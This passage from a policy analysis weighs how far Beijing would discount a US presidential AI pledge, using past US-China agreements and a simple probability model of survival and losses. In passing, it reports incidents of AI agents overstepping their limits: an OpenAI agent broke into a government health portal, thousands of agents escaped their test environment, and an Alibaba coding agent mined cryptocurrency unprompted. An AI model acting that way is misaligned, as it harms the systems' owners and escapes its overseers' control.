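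Scholars like these are probably the best public guide to the arguments that reach Chinese officials. One of Zhang's 2017 co-authors, for example, worked at a centre under the science ministry. But scholars write within political limits, and outsiders don't know which advice the leaders took. Private meetings are a useful check. At a July 2018 session whose organisers did not attribute remarks to individuals, a Chinese expert said American unilateralism had "greatly decreased the credibility of U.S. power", in the words of the EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China and the Future of the Iran Nuclear Deal*. Another recommended splitting the nuclear dispute into stages, with both sides making equal concessions at each one, so that neither had to trust the other very far.

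Some of these experts had not expected the withdrawals. Tao Wenzhao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recalled in June 2017 that people had mostly taken Trump's vow to leave the Paris Agreement as campaign rhetoric (Tao 2017, in *Paris Agreement, Trump and Tide of History*). Chinese analysts presumably take such vows more seriously now.

China's behaviour sometimes depends on the US Senate, though Chinese commentators rarely mention this. According to Rust's *Can China and the United States Cooperate Under Trump 2.0?* (2025), China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 but has not ratified it, and has waited for the United States to do so first. The Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

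### Promises made directly to China

American presidents have also made China several promises on their own authority. Congress did not vote to approve any of those in the table.

| Promise | Main terms | Chinese complaint | American complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three communiqués on relations and Taiwan, 1972, 1979 and 1982 | The US recognises the government in Beijing and intends to reduce arms sales to Taiwan; China says it will strive for a peaceful solution | The US still sells arms and has moved closer to Taipei | China threatens Taiwan militarily |
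| Climate announcement, 2014 | US emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025; Chinese emissions to peak around 2030 | Trump dropped the American target | The terms favoured China |
| Pledge on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Neither government steals business secrets to help its companies | The US runs large spying operations itself | China went back to hacking companies |
| "Phase one" trade deal, 2020 | China buys $200 billion more in American exports over two years; the US reduces some tariffs | The US undermined the deal with new restrictions | China bought far less than it promised |

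The communiqués are the strongest counterexample to the view that executive-only pledges end with the presidency that made them. Presidents Nixon, Carter and Reagan agreed to them, no later president has renounced them, and China still calls them the political foundation of the relationship. The two governments disagree about what they mean. The English text of the 1979 communiqué says that the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses a word that can also mean "recognises".

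In 1982 Reagan's government said it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan and intended to reduce the sales gradually. Reagan recorded privately that the reduction depended on China staying committed to a peaceful solution. Congress had passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, which provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, and sales have continued under presidents of both parties.

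To Beijing, this looks like slow erosion. One Chinese expert told Rust in early 2025 that Washington was gradually "diluting its commitment" to the communiqués. Americans answer that China's military build-up and its exercises around Taiwan have removed the condition for the reductions. Each government can therefore accuse the other of breaking the bargain first, though neither has left it.

Only the climate announcement was clearly abandoned because of a change of president. In its 2020 criticism of the United States, China's Foreign Ministry counted it among three joint climate statements that prepared the way for the Paris Agreement. Trump complained that China had got easier terms, not that it had broken them.

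In the cyber case, the more serious accusation is against China. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions into companies had fallen, though it dated the decline from 2014, before Xi and Obama made the pledge. Trump's administration reaffirmed the pledge in 2017. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and US officials said China had violated its commitment. China denied this, and regularly cites the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. But the pledge covered only theft to help companies, so ordinary spying by either government would not break it.

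China also fell well short on trade, buying less than 60 percent of the American exports it had committed to buy in 2020 and 2021, as calculated by Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's main aircraft explain part of the gap. In an April 2025 government paper, China maintained that it had honoured the trade deal and that the United States had undermined it, partly through export controls. Trump had signed the deal, and Biden neither cancelled it nor removed most of the tariffs it had left in place.

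China's experience therefore differs from Iran's. Three of these four sets of promises survived, at least on paper, one or more changes of party in the White House. China's usual complaint is that Washington formally keeps a promise but adds restrictions or exceptions that reduce its value, which can happen even under the president who made the promise. American officials can reasonably make a similar complaint about China.

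### Is a businessman president easier to bargain with?

Some Chinese analysts have hoped that Trump's interest in deals would make up for his unreliability. Brookings' *What do Chinese analysts expect for China-US relations under Trump 2.0?* cites a Shanghai venture capitalist who argued in the New York Times, after Trump's first victory, that a businessman without much ideology was good for China. The trade war began less than two years later.

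The idea resurfaced when Trump returned. The Brookings essay describes a popular post on the Chinese social network WeChat that gave 14 reasons why Trump was the "least anti-China politician" and claimed that he could be "manipulated, managed, and leveraged." Most analysts were far more pessimistic. Two of them warned China to have no illusions about Trump's transactional style, and many thought rivalry would intensify whoever was president. They mainly advised China to strengthen itself at home by raising domestic demand and relying less on foreign technology. A government that expected American promises to be short-lived would want to do that, though China also had other reasons.

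An expert Rust interviewed before the 2024 election preferred a Democratic administration because it would be more predictable, even though the expert thought Trump might be more willing to make a deal.

An essay by Su Liuqiang, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, suggests that an American promise can also fail while the president who made it is still in office and wants to keep it. Writing in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) before a summit planned for Beijing in May, Su argued that Trump might personally welcome Chinese investment, but hostility in Washington would make any promise about it hard to carry out. A bipartisan group in Congress had introduced a bill in April to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Support for Taiwan in Washington similarly limited what Trump could offer on arms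 sales.

In the same collection, two US-based analysts wrote about how Beijing was likely to respond. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought China saw Trump as an opportunity to change American policy on technology and Taiwan, but would probably not offer enough to secure such changes because it expected Washington to resume competing eventually. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that many Chinese policymakers seemed to expect rivalry to sharpen after the midterm elections or after Trump left office, and wanted to use the time before then to become stronger.

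Both are outsiders' inferences about what Chinese leaders think, but they fit the public advice of Chinese analysts. They suggest that Beijing can find Trump easier to bargain with and still offer him little. A president willing to overturn existing American policy for a deal gives China more to gain, but his successor or Congress then has more reason to reverse the deal.

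## How far would Beijing discount an AI pledge that rests on the president alone?

The United States and China have reached four understandings about artificial intelligence since 2024. On the American side, each rests on a president's word. None of the four is binding in international law, and none requires either country to give up much.

| Understanding | Form | What the US promised | What is missing |
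|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed it at a meeting in Lima | Humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Any way to check |
| New AI talks, May 2026 | China's foreign ministry announced what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing | Talks between the two governments | A date |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Each government issued its own statement after Xi's visit to Washington | Regular exchanges about risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | A definition of an incident |
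| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television | No major military action without a human involved | An account of how it will work |

The first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to 中国网's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the transcript of a Chinese state television programme.

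The promise of May 2026 was only to hold talks, and even those were delayed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a plan for talks before Xi's visit. After many delays, officials squeezed AI into a meeting about trade instead, according to an Economist article republished by ChinaTechNews as *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

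The September statements agree on the dialogue, its next round in November and the incident channel, but not on what to call the technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that both leaders would now use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it artificial intelligence throughout and mentioned no change. The difference is trivial, but with two separate statements the governments could just as easily differ over something important. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in the Chinese television programme that he understood the channel was already running.

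Trump soon made clear that he wanted to promise little more. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). None of this broke the September agreement, which had committed the two countries only to talks.

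Trump and Xi reached the November understanding at a meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep people involved in any decision to start a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

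Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about the agreement on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", China News Service reported. Beijing could see these measures as support for its older complaint that even when Washington keeps a promise, it adds restrictions around it.

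### The AI order that lasted fifteen months

Biden's main domestic AI policy was also a presidential decision. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share their safety test results. Congress never wrote these requirements into statute, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the same day he ordered the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

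Biden's executive order on AI is the most direct precedent for an American pledge on AI, even though it was not a promise to China. This is because Washington can keep a promise about testing or training only if it knows what American companies are doing, and the order was its main legal means of finding out. If Biden had offered Beijing a deal based on the reports companies made under the order, his successor could have ended the American side of the deal with one signature, without mentioning China.

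The Geneva talks ended with the same change of president. A Chinese statement from August 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, had pointed to a second round. The Asia Society mainly blames staffing for the talks' failure to continue. Diplomats and White House security officials ran the American side, and after they left, no agency with technical knowledge of AI had a stake in continuing the talks.

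Trump has not renounced the nuclear statement, and his November 2026 understanding with Xi extends the same idea to other military decisions. He also brought back part of what he had revoked. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests that focus on hacking. Companies can refuse, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was legally binding.

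Of the three AI commitments Biden made alone, only the one that required the least of the United States lasted. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the longer record, in which a hotline with Moscow survived every change of party in the White House and an emissions target did not.

### A model of the discount

A simple model can show how the risk of a new president affects what a pledge is worth to Beijing. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what odds it would assign, or whether it thinks in odds at all, so the numbers below are illustrative.

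Suppose China agrees to hold back some of its AI work if the United States does the same. Let p be the chance that the presidency changes party at an election, and q the chance that the new president then drops the pledge. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8:

survival through one election = 1 − p × q = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

survival through two elections = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The value of p is realistic because the presidency changed party in 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, including each of the last three. The second figure, the chance of surviving two elections, is slightly too low because it ignores that the party that made the pledge could lose power and then return. If that party would always keep its own pledge, the chance rises to 0.40.

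A 60 percent chance of survival might be plenty or far too little, depending on what China stands to lose. Let B be China's gain if both countries keep to the deal, and L its loss if the United States leaves first while China is still holding back. If s is the chance of survival, restraint pays on average only if:

s × B − (1 − s) × L > 0, which means s > L / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the minimum chance of survival that the pledge needs before China should accept it. If L is three times B, the minimum is 3/4, or 0.75, so China should refuse a pledge with a 0.6 chance of surviving. If L is only half of B, the minimum falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and China should accept the same pledge.

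Early detection could make the difference between those two cases. Suppose China loses half of B for every month that it holds back after the United States has stopped. With American politics unchanged, China would lose 3B if it found out after six months and 0.5B if it found out after one.

The discount, the amount by which China marks the promise down, follows from the same figures. A promise that was certain to last would be worth B, so:

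discount = B − [s × B − (1 − s) × L] = (1 − s) × (B + L)

With s at 0.6, the discount is 60 percent of B if China would find out within a month and 160 percent if finding out would take six months. A discount above 100 percent means China would be better off without the deal. So there is no single percentage by which Beijing should discount a president's word.

The least reliable number is q, because it is based on a Republican president leaving pacts that Democrats had joined. A pledge by Trump would have to survive a Democratic successor, and there are few examples of a Democratic president dropping a Republican's promise to a foreign government. Biden kept Trump's trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, and he did not cancel the "phase one" deal with China. If Beijing put q at 0.3 for a Democratic successor, the pledge's chance of surviving one election would be 0.85, above even the 0.75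 threshold. Its chance of surviving two would be 0.72, just below that threshold. Chinese officials who expect both American parties to compete with China anyway might set q much higher.

### Which pledges could Beijing rely on?

The table applies the model to four pledges the United States might make. The losses are rough guesses about how exposed China would be.

| Pledge | L as a multiple of B | Bar | Chance of survival | Discount |
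|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.60 (one election) | 44% |
| Reciprocal testing of models | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 (one election) | 60% |
| Six-month pause in training larger models | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 (no election) | 75% |
| Lasting cap on training | 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 (two elections) | 256% |

If the United States stopped responding on an incident channel, China would lose the warnings it had hoped for and perhaps regret a few it had given. Such a channel resembles the hotline agreement of 1963, which Washington and Moscow both had daily reasons to keep. Its gains may be modest, though, because it can carry only what a government knows, and companies may be slow to discover incidents or report them. According to the Chinese television programme, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told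 Australia on 10 September.

Reciprocal testing would expose China somewhat more, because each side would show the other what its models can do and could not take that knowledge back. Neither government has a body that could make a deal and carry it out, the practical obstacle that the Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI, the US centre that tests advanced models, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. China has no evaluator with clear authority.

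A narrower kind of testing looks more feasible. US nuclear laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, and an official Chinese framework on AI safety also lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a risk. Neither government wants terrorists to learn how to make such weapons. If the United States later stopped cooperating, China would keep what it had learned about making its own models safer.

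The pause is the least certain of the four. It would end before the next election, so the risk comes from the president who made it. The table assumes that there is one chance in four that he drops it within six months, and that China would take four months to notice. It then clears its bar by a small margin. If the chance were above one in three, it would fail. (The other rows leave out the risk of a reversal by the same president, which makes those pledges look somewhat safer than they are.)

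A lasting cap fails by a wide margin because it has to outlive several presidents, and because Chinese companies might have fewer chips and engineers ready for a quick restart after years under it. The model somewhat understates the cap's value, since it counts a pledge that lapses after seven years as a total failure. The discount for a ten-year promise should reflect the seven years of benefits China would have had. But those benefits help only if China can catch up again afterwards, and a large American lead might be permanent.

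Each percentage is relative to that pledge's own full value. If Beijing thinks the danger of losing control of AI is serious, a pause it discounts by three quarters could still be worth more to it than an incident channel it discounts by less than half.

### What better terms could change

The usual remedies for an unreliable promise affect different parts of the model, and the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal show where each remedy can fail.

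A notice period is meant to reduce L by giving China time to prepare before the United States resumes. The Paris Agreement had a long one, but it gave other countries little protection because Trump stopped carrying out American commitments years before the legal exit. An AI deal that required 90 days' notice of withdrawal would have the same weakness. A better rule would require notice of the restricted act itself, such as starting a training run above the limit, and would keep the limit in force until the 90 days were over. The notice period should also be at least as long as Chinese companies would need to restart.

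Even that rule works only if the president announces the exit. Trump announced all of his withdrawals, so neither Iran nor the members of the Paris Agreement had to detect them. The greater danger in AI is that a company or a military laboratory quietly resumes work while the government either doesn't know or still claims to be complying. Verification addresses this danger by shortening the time before China finds out. In the model, cutting that time from six months to one was enough to save the deal.

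Verification does little to stop a president from withdrawing. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, and Trump left the deal anyway. The Iran deal needed inspectors only in Iran, because anyone could see whether American sanctions were in force. An AI deal would need them in both countries, at data centres that each regards as military assets. If inspectors could see only the largest sites, China would still have to guess about the rest.

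Matched steps would limit how much either side could lose at once. Iran lacked that protection when its sanctions relief stopped, because it had already shipped out most of its enriched uranium. If China and the United States replaced the six-month pause with six one-month pauses, each starting only after inspectors had verified the previous one, China would risk one month of one-sided restraint instead of four. With a loss of half of B per month, L falls from 2B to 0.5B, and the bar drops from 0.67 to 0.33.

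Some steps can't be matched so neatly, because the knowledge gained from them can't be taken away. Iran's engineers would have kept what they learned from advanced centrifuges whatever happened to the machines. A laboratory that trains one forbidden model also keeps what it learned, even if it deletes the model.

The simplest way to remove the electoral risk is to have the pledge expire before a new president can break it. The next president takes office in January 2029, so a two-year pledge made in December 2026 would end just before then. Washington and Beijing already manage their trade dispute with short, renewable deals. Before the September summit they extended the results of earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi's official account of the visit. In November the future of their tariff truce seemed to depend on another meeting between Trump and Xi, planned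 for December in Miami.

Expiry dates also create problems. Every renewal gives each side a chance to demand more, and if nobody acts, the pledge ends. The sanctions waivers in the Iran deal worked that way, while Iran's limits lasted for years without renewal. An AI pledge should at least end for both countries on the same day. Even then, companies in both might spend the last months stockpiling chips and data to use once it expires.

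The remaining option is to increase s by making a successor less likely to want to leave. The record of American treaties suggests that support from both parties matters more here than legal form. That support may be easier to find on AI than it was on climate or Iran. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres in the United States comes from both parties. But support for restricting China's access to chips also comes from both parties, and a president could win votes for such restrictions much more easily than for a promise to Beijing.

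Congress might also have to vote because private companies build the leading American models and a president has no general power to stop them. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. He called it "morally binding", and its text left open whether to turn the steps into law. If a president promised China a pause on this basis, the pledge would depend on six companies keeping their word to him, and any of them could back out even without a change of president.

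### Could the same president drop it?

Elections are the main danger in the model, but a president can also reverse himself within a term, as Trump did with his tariffs on Mexico and Canada. If Beijing thinks there is a 20 percent chance per year that the president who made a pledge will abandon it, a two-year pledge has a 0.64 chance of lasting its full term (0.8 × 0.8), hardly better than the 0.6 chance of surviving an election.

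The AI industry may also move too fast for elections to matter much, in which case the model measures the wrong risk. If the most dangerous systems arrive in 2027, Trump has to keep his promise for those few months, and it doesn't matter that the pledge might have survived until 2033. A limit can also stop working while everyone obeys it. Biden's order applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer. The United States could keep to a cap like that and still build stronger AI models, much as it could miss its Paris target without breaking the agreement.

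Speed also raises L. In September Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If Chinese leaders believe the same, they may think that even one month of one-sided restraint could make them lose the contest. If L is 20 times B, the bar is about 0.95, and hardly any promise between rival governments is that safe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to their competition, which makes it very difficult for them to act together.

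### A pause that freezes the American lead

Beijing may have a more basic objection than the risk of an American exit. China had about a seventh of America's computing power for AI in September 2026, according to the estimate in the Economist article, so if both countries stop, America would stay ahead. China has long avoided bilateral negotiations where it sees itself as behind, and its officials worry that talk of safety is a pretext for protecting the American lead.

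Recent events could easily lead a Chinese official to conclude that Americans who want an AI deal and those who don't want one both aim to keep the United States ahead. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. He also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese laboratories from training on the output of American models. Chinese state media called his proposed slowdown a ploy. Two weeks later, Trump boasted about the American lead and promised to keep it.

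Other Chinese commentators think Washington is talking because it is afraid of falling behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media carried this view before the September summit and also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless. The two theories contradict each other about who is winning, but both imply that the American offer is a tactic.

In the model, this suspicion reduces B. With L fixed at 3, the bar rises from 0.75 to about 0.91 as B falls from 1 to 0.3. If China gains nothing from the deal, the bar reaches 1. A treaty approved by all 100 senators would not help, because Beijing would not want the promise even if it were perfectly reliable. This may be the strongest reason to doubt that durability is the main obstacle.

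But B can also grow. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, said in 2026 that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Chinese companies have had scares too, including an Alibaba coding agent that started mining cryptocurrency without being asked. If fears like these tripled B to 3 while L stayed at 3, the bar would fall to 0.5, and a pledge with a 0.6 chance of surviving an election would be worth accepting.

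An adviser to the Chinese government also told The Economist that China may no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to the supply of American chips, because its laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. That suggests Beijing could become more willing to deal as the gap with American laboratories narrows, but it could equally decide that it no longer needs a deal. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles from the September summit and thought further progress "might also need some accident or crisis."

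Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in 2024 China treated the AI dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If Beijing still sees the dialogue that way, it might accept a doubtful American pledge for the sake of good relations, but it might also abandon a useful one over Taiwan or tariffs.

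### Washington discounts Chinese promises too

An AI pledge between the two countries would also have to convince American officials. Xi faces no elections, but they worry that China would agree and then cheat, or that its agencies would never carry out the promise. They can cite the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking and the American exports that China promised in 2020 to buy but did not, though China disputes both complaints.

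AI has added new reasons for distrust. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that such methods were standard in the industry. Some American officials suspect China of sending spies to unofficial AI discussions among academics. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier official talks, said that Chinese delegates kept to a script and that the Americans could not tell whether anyone in the room had authority to negotiate. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) expected future dealings with Beijing to involve "testing commitments", which amounts to discounting them.

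By the same formula, if Washington thinks there is a one-in-three chance that China would secretly break a cap, s is 0.67. With L at three times B, the bar is again 0.75, so the United States should refuse even if Beijing trusted it completely. Verification would help the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and company employees already reveal a good deal about American laboratories, while Chinese laboratories have no comparable source of leaks.

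The two discounts can also reinforce each other. A Chinese government that expects the next president to drop a pledge would sensibly keep chips, data and engineers ready for a quick restart. American intelligence agencies would probably notice, and they could not easily tell these preparations from a plan to cheat. They would advise the president to prepare as well, which would give Beijing more reason to think the American promise was temporary.
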